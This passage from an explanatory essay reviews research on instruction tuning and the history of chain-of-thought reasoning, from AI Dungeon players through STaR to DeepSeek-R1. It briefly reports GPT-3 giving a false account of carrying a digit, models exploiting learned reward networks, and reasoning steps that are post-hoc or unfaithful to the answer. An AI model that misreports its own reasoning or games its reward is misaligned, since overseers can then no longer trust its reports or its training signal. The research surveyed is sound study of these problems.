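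In another experiment, they replaced the example in each instruction with one that had the right form but a wrong answer. This made almost no difference when the model trained on up to 50 items per task, and only a slight difference with 200. But wrong examples lowered performance when they appeared in the test prompt.

In their experiments, training on a single item per task raised the share of correct answers on classification tasks from 13% to 43%, but picking at random from the permitted answers gives 42.6%. Tuning also raised the share of answers in a permitted form from 27% to 97%, so nearly all of the early gain could have come from learning to give one of the listed answers. With 200 items per task, the score rose to 52%, which random guessing doesn't explain.

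Kung and Peng conclude that models may pick up superficial patterns without using instructions as people do. Their design also allows a milder interpretation, because the models always had another way to find out what the task was, as a person would. When Kung and Peng stripped the definitions, each instruction still contained two correct examples, and when they made the example wrong, the definition was still there. The stripped definitions may also help explain why definitions helped so much with classification in Natural Instructions. If much of their value lay in listing the permitted answers, keeping only that list would lower performance only slightly.

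They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions, and here the full definition clearly mattered. Removing definitions from the test prompts lowered Alpaca's score from 44 to 35 on free-text tasks, but only from 45 to 42 on classification, where a list of possible answers can stand in for a definition.

### Instruction following from very little

If tuning mainly teaches the form of an answer, it shouldn't take much data. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter model, also called LIMA, on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Online workers compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and rated LIMA's reply as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.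 LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model tuned on 52 times as much data. Of 50 replies examined more closely, 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training only teaches it which style or format to use with people. The French translations fit this well, since FLAN's base model could translate before tuning. But the result doesn't establish the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that success with a few examples shows only that superficial methods work to some degree, and leaves open how much of the change is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that nobody had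 defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Supporters have pointed variously to small datasets, small changes to the weights and good prompts, which are different kinds of evidence. The paper offers a formal definition based on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a program can be.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and removed the instructions. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the responses from LIMA's dataset, leaving each instruction blank. In the notation above, they trained $p(y)$ rather than $p(y \mid x)$, so nothing in the training linked a response to a request. They trained other models on only one narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title. A language model then judged each model's replies against those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version, with a 50% win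 rate meaning equal quality.

| What the model trained on | Llama-2-7B, share of wins | OLMo-7B, share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems would still write a recipe or a biography when asked for one. It used the style of its training data only when the request resembled a poetry prompt. Training on chess was the exception and gave little or no improvement, perhaps because lists of moves are so unlike ordinary answers.

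Base models already link many instructions with suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. For Llama-2-7B, the figure was 80% before tuning and 77% after. However, the base model gives other continuations, such as a second instruction, a higher probability than either response.

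They even got a model to follow instructions without further training. Their three hand-written rules gradually raised the probability of ending the text, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should". Combining these rules with Llama-2-7B's own probabilities raised its win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Instruction data in pretraining, which has become common, could also help explain this result. Llama-2's developers don't rule it out, but OLMo's did not intentionally include any, and the two models gave similar results.

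A model can use instructions even if instruction tuning did not teach it to. If a model trained only on responses produces a tiramisu recipe on request, it must be using the word "tiramisu". Hewitt and colleagues found that a model can learn this link in pretraining, and Kung and Peng note that pretrained models may already have some understanding of instructions. Most of the evidence against tuning concerns only whether tuning taught models to use instructions, so it does not show that they ignore them.

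An apparent conflict with FLAN remains, since FLAN did much worse when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from training. But the two experiments removed different things. Without instructions, FLAN still saw each English sentence followed by its French translation, so it learned to translate without being asked, which prepared it poorly for following instructions. Hewitt and colleagues removed the whole input and kept responses in the style of a helpful assistant. The tests also differed. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on academic tasks, while Hewitt and colleagues measured a judge's preference between replies. Even in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, ordinary instruction tuning won more often than response-only training on both models, so the instructions still helped.

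In one respect this makes the models look more like Cole's volunteers, who also brought most of what they needed to a new task. But the volunteers did what the instruction asked, and the results with misleading prompts suggest that most of the models tested in 2023 did not. Those models are old by 2026 standards, and GPT-4's better results suggest that the gap was already closing. Developers have since mixed written reasoning steps into the training responses, so current models have learned from much more than pairs of requests and answers.

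### Brain recordings

In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) compared how closely the internal activity of 8 pretrained models and 17 instruction-tuned ones resembled human brain activity. They used brain scans of people who had read or listened to stories and sentences, gave each model the same text, and recorded the activity in its layers. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the model's activity, and scored each model by the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity on passages not used to fit the formula.

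Tuning raised this score by 6.2% on average, though some of the larger models improved little or not at all. To find out why, Aw and colleagues tuned one model on 52,000 examples with the instructions and again without them. The score rose both times, but more with the instructions. Across all the models, the score correlated with model size (0.95) and world knowledge (0.81), but only weakly with most kinds of problem-solving.

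*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) similarly reports that models trained to suit human users resemble brain signals more than their pretrained versions do. It finds that this training matters more than model size, which is in tension with the very strong correlation with size in the other experiment.

This evidence comes from inside the models, but it has little to do with following instructions, because the people in the scanner were taking in stories rather than carrying out a task. A linear formula can also succeed because two systems hold similar information, even if they process it differently. For the one measure of behaviour, Aw and colleagues compared how improbable a model rated each word with how long people took to read it, and found that instruction tuning generally did not improve the match.

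### Human errors

Tuned models do resemble people more in some of their mistakes. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted classic experiments on human judgment. One offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Most people take the certain money, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. But when the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to prefer the larger prize. This shift is called the certainty effect. The paper scored it as the share of choices for the $3,000 option in the first version minus the share in the second, so a model unaffected by certainty scores zero.

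The original GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor 0.24, and a version also trained on human feedback 0.67. Mistral, an openly available model, went from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning. Tuning also increased belief bias, the tendency Evans and colleagues had found in people to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One score measured how much better a model was at rejecting invalid arguments when the conclusion was hard to believe than when the argument was about made-up things. It rose from 0.04 to 0.65 across the GPT-3 family. Results were mixed for a third bias, in which a clearly inferior option sways the choice between two others, and the effect was sometimes the opposite of the one in people.

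The base models may have scored near zero because they are poor at answering questions, rather than because they were rational. A model whose choices don't depend on the content of the question would also score about zero. Tuning might therefore have revealed a bias rather than created one.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo and T5, which had shown different patterns of bias after tuning. In OLMo, tuning had pushed the certainty effect slightly below zero. The researchers tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each to allow for chance, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models tuned on the same data, contrary to what we would expect if the biases came from the instruction data. On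 a measure of how well the models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03.

Both numbers are small, so neither grouping is sharp. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining text. However, the same pattern appeared with Llama-2 and Mistral, two models that other people had tuned on shared datasets. It also fits the finding that base models already link requests with suitable answers. The pretraining text is a likely source of both this ability and the preference for the certain $3,000, since the people who wrote it follow instructions and often share that preference.

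## From written solutions to "Let's think step by step", 2017 to 2022

Researchers first got neural networks to write out steps by training them on the kind of solutions people write for one another in textbooks, exam guides and online forums. This was several years before anyone tried asking for steps in a prompt.

### Training on worked solutions

For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Wang Ling and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with an explanation in ordinary words. One problem is to find how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. Its explanation is that there are 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, so the answer is 9 + 90 × 2 + 401 × 3 = 1,392. Ling and colleagues trained a network from scratch to write explanations like this one and then choose an answer. The network got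 only 36% of the problems right, but guessing among the five options gets 20%, and simpler networks trained on the same data did hardly better than that.

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI started from a pretrained model instead. Their *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems with written solutions, which later became a standard test. To see how much the steps mattered, they trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number. It solved about 5% of the problems, while the same model trained on full solutions solved 21%. They also used GPT-3 to generate 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to choose among them. This system scored 55% on a test made from GSM8K, and a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

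Both projects needed thousands of written solutions. A way of getting steps without any training turned up in an unlikely place.

### Arithmetic in a text adventure

GPT-3 could write poems and simple programs when it came out in 2020, but it failed at most multiplication problems. Few people had direct access to it. Others used it through the paid version of AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model continues a story as the player types. The Marginal Revolution blog post *GPT-3, etc* (July 2020) quotes a reader's email about players who were using the game to write code, translate Chinese and learn pharmacology.

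In the same month, players found that the model could get sums right that it otherwise got wrong if a character in the story worked through them step by step. Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) credits the discovery to early users of AI Dungeon and OpenAI's service. On the message board 4chan, the character was Holo, a wolf girl from a Japanese anime. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, mention a Twitter user, KaryoKleptid, whose dialogues got GPT-3 to split maths problems into steps and check possible answers one by one. Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* dates two of this user's posts to 17 July 2020.

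Branwen suggests that people seldom show their working in ordinary text, so a base model usually gives an answer straight away. In a story where one character patiently explains a sum to another, however, the working is the likely continuation. On this account, the fictional character helped because the players had found a kind of text in which steps are normal, and it didn't matter that the text was fiction.

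Another early user, Zachary Robertson, published long stretches of dialogue with the model in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. Robertson wanted the model to add up a list of numbers and first asked it how to do so. After some confused replies, the dialogue arrived at a method of splitting off the first number and adding it to a running total. Robertson then used one copy of the model to split the list and another to add. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, this produced the correct running totals of 9, 12, 16 and 21.

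The model did worse on larger sums. When it was reminded to carry and asked again for 455 plus 38, it gave 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry this time. The correct answer is 493, so it had not carried. After a correction, it got 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76 right, but then gave 1,241 for 115 plus 23. The remark about carrying is an early example of a model giving a plausible but false account of how it reached its answer.

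These dialogues are weak evidence of how well the method worked. Nobody counted successes and failures over a fixed set of problems, and people share their best results. In Robertson's dialogues, the human also corrected mistakes and decided how to split the task. One reader commented that the examples that looked most impressive would tend to be those where the human's contribution was hardest to see. Another reader tried to reproduce the results and got nothing similar. A possible reason is that, according to Branwen's page on *GPT-3*, AI Dungeon used the older and weaker GPT-2 for the first reply to any custom prompt. A reader who gave up after one reply may not have reached GPT-3.

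### Scratchpads

More than a year later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tested the idea systematically in *Show Your Work*. They attributed models' failures at long calculations partly to the network's fixed number of layers. To address this, they had the model write intermediate results in a scratchpad, a stretch of text between the question and the answer.

Their training example for 29 + 57 follows the method children learn at school. The first line of the scratchpad holds the two numbers and a carry of 0. The second records that 9 + 7 leaves a 6 and a carry of 1, with 2 + 5 still to add. The third adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, giving 86. After the scratchpad closes, the model gives 86 as its answer. The model needs to add only single digits at each line, because the scratchpad holds everything else.

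Nye and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of one to eight digits. Models with a scratchpad learned to add once they were above a certain size, while models without one failed at every size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely. Larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones, which suggests they had learned some of the procedure as well as its results.

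They also tested larger models on evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, and on predicting the output of short, automatically generated Python programs. For these tasks, they tried both prompting with a few examples and fine-tuning.

| Task | Exemplars, direct answer | Exemplars, scratchpad | Fine-tuned, direct answer | Fine-tuned, scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 50.7% |
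| Python programs | 11% | 26.5% | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% figure depends on lenient scoring. With exemplars alone, the model kept giving its final value the wrong variable name, and strict scoring would have put the figure near zero. On programs written by people, a model trained on 374 tasks did worse with a scratchpad (5%) than without one (10%), and the scratchpad did better only after Nye and colleagues added more training programs. So a model had to learn the format before the steps helped, and at first the difficulty of learning it could outweigh the benefit of the steps.

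### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022 a team at Google, including Jason Wei and Maarten Bosma from the FLAN project, combined written solutions with prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples in the prompt, including the one about Roger's tennis balls, and changed no weights. In their main illustration, the new problem is to find how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more.

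When the exemplars gave only answers, the model answered 27. This looks like a guess of about the right size, since no obvious slip leads to it (23 + 6 is 29 and 20 + 6 is 26). When the exemplars included working, the model wrote that the cafeteria started with 23 apples, had 23 − 20 = 3 after using 20, and had 3 + 6 = 9 after getting 6 more. Once "23 − 20 =" is written, the next token requires only a small subtraction, and the last step then requires only a small addition. The Roger exemplar contains no subtraction, so the model can't have copied its calculation from there.

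Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them for four sets of maths problems. For a fifth set, the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues had collected, they used four solutions from the training data. They tested several families of models, the largest being Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, PaLM solved 18% of problems with ordinary exemplars and 57% with chains of thought. This beat the 55% that OpenAI had reached with fine-tuning and a verifier, and required only eight written solutions instead of thousands.

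Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. *NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple explanation. If a model gets each step right with probability $P$, and mistakes are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $P^n$. With five steps, 99% accuracy per step gives 95% overall, 90% gives 59%, and 60% gives 8%, at which point a model might do better by guessing. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement in single steps can make a large difference to whole problems.

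Wei and colleagues also found little or no benefit on problems that take a single step, and accuracy sometimes fell. We would expect this if steps help by passing on intermediate results, because a one-step problem has none. The gain was minimal on a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, such as where to go to be among people. On questions that require combining facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water, PaLM with a chain of thought scored 75.6%. The previous best, 69.4%, came from a different system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps.

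Two artificial tasks tested whether models could solve problems longer than those in their exemplars. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the other, it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it and others had not. The exemplars for the first task used two-word names, and the test included names of three and four words. Direct answering failed on the longer problems in both tasks. Large models with a chain of thought solved many of them, though fewer than at the original length. Students who study worked examples also do best on new problems with the same structure, but the comparison is loose because the models only had to repeat a familiar step more times.

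The results did not depend much on who wrote the steps. Two other members of the team wrote their own versions, the first writer made a terser set, and three more sets came from the solutions in GSM8K. All beat ordinary exemplars by a wide margin. This matters because small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Other researchers had found that reordering the exemplars alone could move GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 54% to 93%.

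### Equations, dots and late explanations

Steps could have helped for several reasons, and Wei and colleagues tried to separate them by changing what the exemplars contained. They ran these tests, called ablations, on two Google models, PaLM and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA.

The first ablation tested whether the model only needed to write down the right equation. The exemplars gave an equation and then the answer, with no words. For the apples problem, this would be 23 − 20 + 6 = 9. This helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, so writing the equation can't explain most of the gain there. Wei and colleagues conclude that the harder problems are too difficult to turn into an equation without putting some of the reasoning into words first. A person can see the equation for the apples problem at once, but most people would have to work out what to write for a problem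 with five dependent quantities.

The second ablation tested whether the extra passes through the network were enough. The exemplars contained a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation, so that the model would get more passes but no intermediate results to read. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answering. This counts against the idea that any additional tokens would help, and it matches the prediction from inner speech that irrelevant words can't replace relevant ones.

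However, comparing the dots with the steps wasn't fair. The equation for the apples has at most 15 characters, counting spaces, so the model would get far fewer extra passes from dots than from the full chain of thought. The models also hadn't been trained to use dots, and later experimenters who did train models this way got different results. The ablation shows that a short row of dots doesn't help a model that hasn't been trained to use them, but it didn't test longer rows or the effect of training.

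In the third ablation, the exemplars contained the same worked solutions but gave the answer before the steps. If the solutions helped only by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge, they should still have helped in this order, but accuracy was again about the same as with direct answering. The benefit must therefore depend on the model writing something useful before it answers. In this condition the steps were an explanation given after the fact, like the reasons given by Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, and they didn't improve accuracy.

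Together, the ablations are good evidence that the content of the steps matters for problems like those in GSM8K. They don't show that the model uses every step, or that it uses them the way a reader would.

### Reading the chains

Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's chains of thought on GSM8K, 50 that led to right answers and 50 that led to wrong ones. Of the 50 with right answers, 48 contained correct reasoning and two reached the answer by coincidence. Of the 50 with wrong answers, 23 were almost correct, with an arithmetic slip, a misplaced number or one missing step. The other 27 had serious errors in understanding or coherence.

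The two samples were the same size, which makes LaMDA look better than it was. Even with a chain of thought, it solved only about 14% of these problems, so wrong answers were about six times as common as right ones. People reading by hand also make mistakes, and Wei and colleagues thank Sid Maxwell for pointing one out in the first version of their analysis.

Few right answers followed bad reasoning, which is some evidence that the answers depend on the steps. But reading the steps shows only whether they are correct. Testing whether they are faithful requires a different kind of experiment.

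### A phrase in place of examples

In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the exemplars weren't essential. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then fed everything back to it with a second prompt asking for the final answer. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 improved from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step school problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked exemplars still did better there, at about 49%.

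Kojima and colleagues also tried other phrases on MultiArith. "First," got 77.3%, nearly as much as "Let's think step by step". "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8%, and a remark about a good restaurant nearby got 17.5%, so neither was a real improvement on using no phrase. Irrelevant remarks had done no such harm in Webson and Pavlick's experiments, probably because their models also had solved examples, whereas here only the phrase could make written steps more likely. The success of "First," also suggests that the model needed an opening that solutions often have, rather than an instruction to think.

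Current models often write steps without any such phrase, so adding it usually changes much less than it did in 2022.

### Voting over many chains

Wei and colleagues had the model take its most probable token every time, so it wrote a single chain of thought per problem. In March 2022 Xuezhi Wang, who had also worked on chain-of-thought prompting, and other colleagues at Google proposed drawing many chains at random and keeping the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency. If $m$ chains end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the chosen answer is

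$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 when chain $i$ ends in $a$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose each chain has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer, and no single wrong answer has more than a 10% chance. One chain will then be wrong more often than right. But among 40 chains the right answer should get about 16 votes and its closest rival about 4. With 40 chains, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from about 57% to 74%.

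Voting helps when the chains that go wrong reach different answers. If most chains make the same mistake, as most people do on the bat-and-ball problem, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also counts only final answers, so a chain that reaches 9 apples through nonsensical steps counts as much as one that reaches it by subtraction.

Wang and colleagues introduced the method by observing that people think in different ways and that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer. But a person who solves a problem twice remembers the first attempt, while each chain starts afresh from the question, so the method is more like polling 40 people separately than having one person reconsider the problem.

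### What the inventors took from people

Ling and Cobbe borrowed most literally, by training on solutions that people had written. The AI Dungeon players borrowed from fiction and from the experience of having someone explain a sum. Early descriptions often refer to schoolwork. Nye and colleagues use primary-school long addition as an example, and their title begins with "Show Your Work", an instruction teachers give pupils. One early user's post, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, describes the method as the same one "you'd ask a student to use". Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, compare the steps to working on scratch paper.

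Wei and colleagues appeal to introspection, asking readers to consider "one's own thought process" when solving a maths problem. They give the example of Jane, who has 10 flowers left after giving 2 to her mother and 7 after giving 3 more to her father. They cite no research for this. They say the method came from two ideas in machine learning, training on written solutions and prompting with exemplars.

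Ibrahim and Cheng's claim that the insight came from cognitive science and psychology therefore doesn't fit the origins of chain-of-thought prompting. The players of 2020 and Wei and colleagues drew on common knowledge about working through problems, and neither applied a psychological theory. Kojima and colleagues did call arithmetic and symbolic puzzles "system-2 tasks", after dual-process theory, but the term only labels the tasks, and the method would be the same without it. People wrote out sums long before psychology existed, so the idea need not have come from psychology, even if Newell and Simon had long since made step-by-step problem-solving familiar in AI.

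It is less clear whether the later researchers got the idea from the players. By 2026 Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* included an article by Reisner titled *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. The players had the idea first, but Branwen describes the academic versions as rediscoveries. When discussing how much results vary with the choice of exemplars, Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell's paper, which credits KaryoKleptid and Robertson. They could have learned of the dialogues from that paper, but the citation doesn't show that they did.

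Wei and colleagues grant that the text looks like a solution, but say they called it a chain of thought to convey that it mimics a step-by-step thought process. They add that solutions and explanations usually come after the answer. That is a fair reason to avoid "explanation", but "scratchpad" was already available and names only the place where the writing goes, so McDermott would presumably have preferred it.

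Wei et al. (2022) were cautious about what a chain of thought reveals. They call it an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour that suggests how the model might have reached its answer and where it went wrong, but they add that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer remains an open question".

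## Training models to write the steps, 2022 to 2026

The strongest openly available models now write steps by default, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models. Companies sell longer or shorter chains of thought as an "effort" setting. Developers trained models to write steps, first through instruction tuning and later through reinforcement learning.

### Written steps in the instruction data

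In October 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google extended FLAN's approach to about 1,800 tasks in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. Their training data included nine datasets whose responses contained written steps. Tuning made the models better at solving problems with a chain of thought when these datasets were included, but worse when they were left out, presumably because most of the remaining responses were short answers. The tuned version of PaLM also did better on hard, unfamiliar problems when the prompt included "Let's think step by step", while the untuned version did not produce useful steps in response.

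In the notation used earlier, this kind of training minimises $-\log p(s, a \mid q)$, so the model learns to predict the steps $s$ as well as the answer $a$. Chen and colleagues note that some developers instead train models to give the answer before the steps. This makes replies faster and prevents errors in the steps from affecting the answer, but the model can no longer split the problem into parts before answering.

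Either way, people have to supply the steps. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) quotes researchers who doubt that people can do this well, because writing out every small step is a burden and people probably lack direct access to many of the steps in their own thinking. The second reason is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's work.

### A model that writes its own training data

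Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had already found a way to get a model to write most of the steps itself. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only about ten worked exemplars. It repeats the following loop:

1. Put the exemplars before each question and have the model write steps and an answer.
2. Keep the steps that end in the right answer and discard the rest.
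3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and have it write steps again. Keep the steps that now reach the right answer, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
5. Start again with the newly tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, it scored 72.5% after this training. It scored 60.0% after fine-tuning to answer directly and 36.6% with exemplars alone. A fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On adding numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% when trained on sums and answers without steps.

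Without the hints, the loop approximates a simple kind of reinforcement learning. If $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ are the steps and answer that the model writes for question $q_i$, and $a_i$ is the right answer, the training pushes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_i = a_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{s}_i, \hat{a}_i \mid q_i)\right].$$

A wrong answer contributes nothing, and the formula has no term for whether the steps make sense. Zelikman and colleagues assume that steps leading to right answers are better on average. That seems likely, but a guess among five options is right one time in five, so some bad reasoning will reach the right answer and be counted.

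A model given the answer "grocery cart" as a hint only has to find a reason for it, much as people did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments when asked to explain a choice. Deleting the hint before training then teaches the model to write this justification as if it had led to the answer. Training on justifications can still make a model better at solving problems, since the hints made accuracy improve faster on arithmetic.

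*STaR* opens by remarking that human decisions often result from extended chains of thought, but it names expert iteration, a reinforcement learning technique, as its inspiration. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes two successors. V-STaR also uses the model's wrong solutions, to train a verifier, and Quiet-STaR has the model generate hidden text before each token it predicts.

### Rewarding only the answer

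OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company showed users only a summary of the chain of thought and published little about the training. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti recall in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025) that OpenAI confirmed in the release notes that reinforcement learning was crucial, but outsiders had to guess the rest. Some thought OpenAI had scored each step separately, and others suspected it had used a search through many possible continuations.

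In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that a much simpler method was enough. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. It prompted the model to reason before answering. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Nothing scored the content of the steps. DeepSeek decided against using a neural network to assign rewards because models in large training runs can learn to exploit such a network's weaknesses.

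For each question, the model wrote 16 replies. The training program scored reply $i$, with reward $r_i$, against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose all 16 replies follow the format and 4 have the right answer. Each right reply then gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of each whole reply according to its score. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no reply is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

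R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Voting over many chains raised it to 86.7%. Both final figures are well above the average for human competitors. Some accounts, including *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), give 71.0%, the figure from the first version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9%.

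The model's replies also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek says this came "solely" from the model's own adaptation. But 8,200 steps into training, its engineers doubled the maximum reply length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit can't explain the earlier growth, so DeepSeek's claim is partly right.

DeepSeek tried to avoid borrowing from people by using no human solutions in R1-Zero's final training. It suspected that they would hold a model back, partly because people often leave out the moments when they check or reconsider. But the base model had already been pretrained on human solutions, along with a great deal of other mathematics and code written by people and some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that this material let the base model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement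 learning to select from.

### The cost of readable steps

R1-Zero's steps were hard to read. They sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining, because the model was not rewarded for staying in one language. For R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and fine-tuned the base model on them before reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these examples included R1-Zero output that human annotators had filtered and corrected. Some of R1's humanlike manner therefore came from people editing its training data.

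DeepSeek also added a reward equal to the share of chain-of-thought words in the intended language. The scores below are percentages.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad 2024 | Graduate-level science | Following explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
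| Fine-tuned on broader data | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

The large fall in the second row exaggerates how much readability hurts performance, because that model had not yet been through reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek attributes the fall to the small number of readable examples. It is fairer to compare R1-Zero with the finished R1, which did slightly better on AIME but worse on the olympiad and the science questions, although these models differ in many ways besides readability. The cleanest evidence comes from a separate experiment on the language reward, in which DeepSeek found a "slight degradation" in performance. It kept the reward because people prefer steps they can read.

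This training also changed how people should prompt these models. DeepSeek found that exemplars consistently made R1 worse, and advises users to describe the problem and the format they want. The technique that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022 thus hurt R1, which already writes steps. Users of newer models adjust the effort setting instead. *Exstill* reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's setting from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens.

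### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known evidence that human habits had emerged comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model was solving the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. It squared both sides, rearranged the result, and later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it started again. DeepSeek also found that "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections during training.

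After the exclamation in the published extract, the model goes back to the beginning, squaring both sides and preparing to square them a second time, as it had done before. It may have found a mistake in the part DeepSeek left out, but the extract doesn't show a discovery.

The habit may also have existed before reinforcement learning. Ebouky and colleagues cite Liu and others, who found similar passages in the output of base models, including the one DeepSeek started from. They also cite Yue and others, who found that base models, when sampled enough times, already produce the kinds of solution that reinforcement learning is supposed to teach. On this view, reinforcement learning made an existing habit more frequent, which could still be a large practical improvement. Some later steps may also contribute nothing to the answer, since probes described in Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* show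 that models sometimes keep writing steps after they have settled on one.

### Seeding four habits

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, its success should depend on the model's habits beforehand. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with four habits that they also attribute to expert human problem-solvers:

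- **Verification:** checking a result.
- **Backtracking:** abandoning an approach that isn't working.
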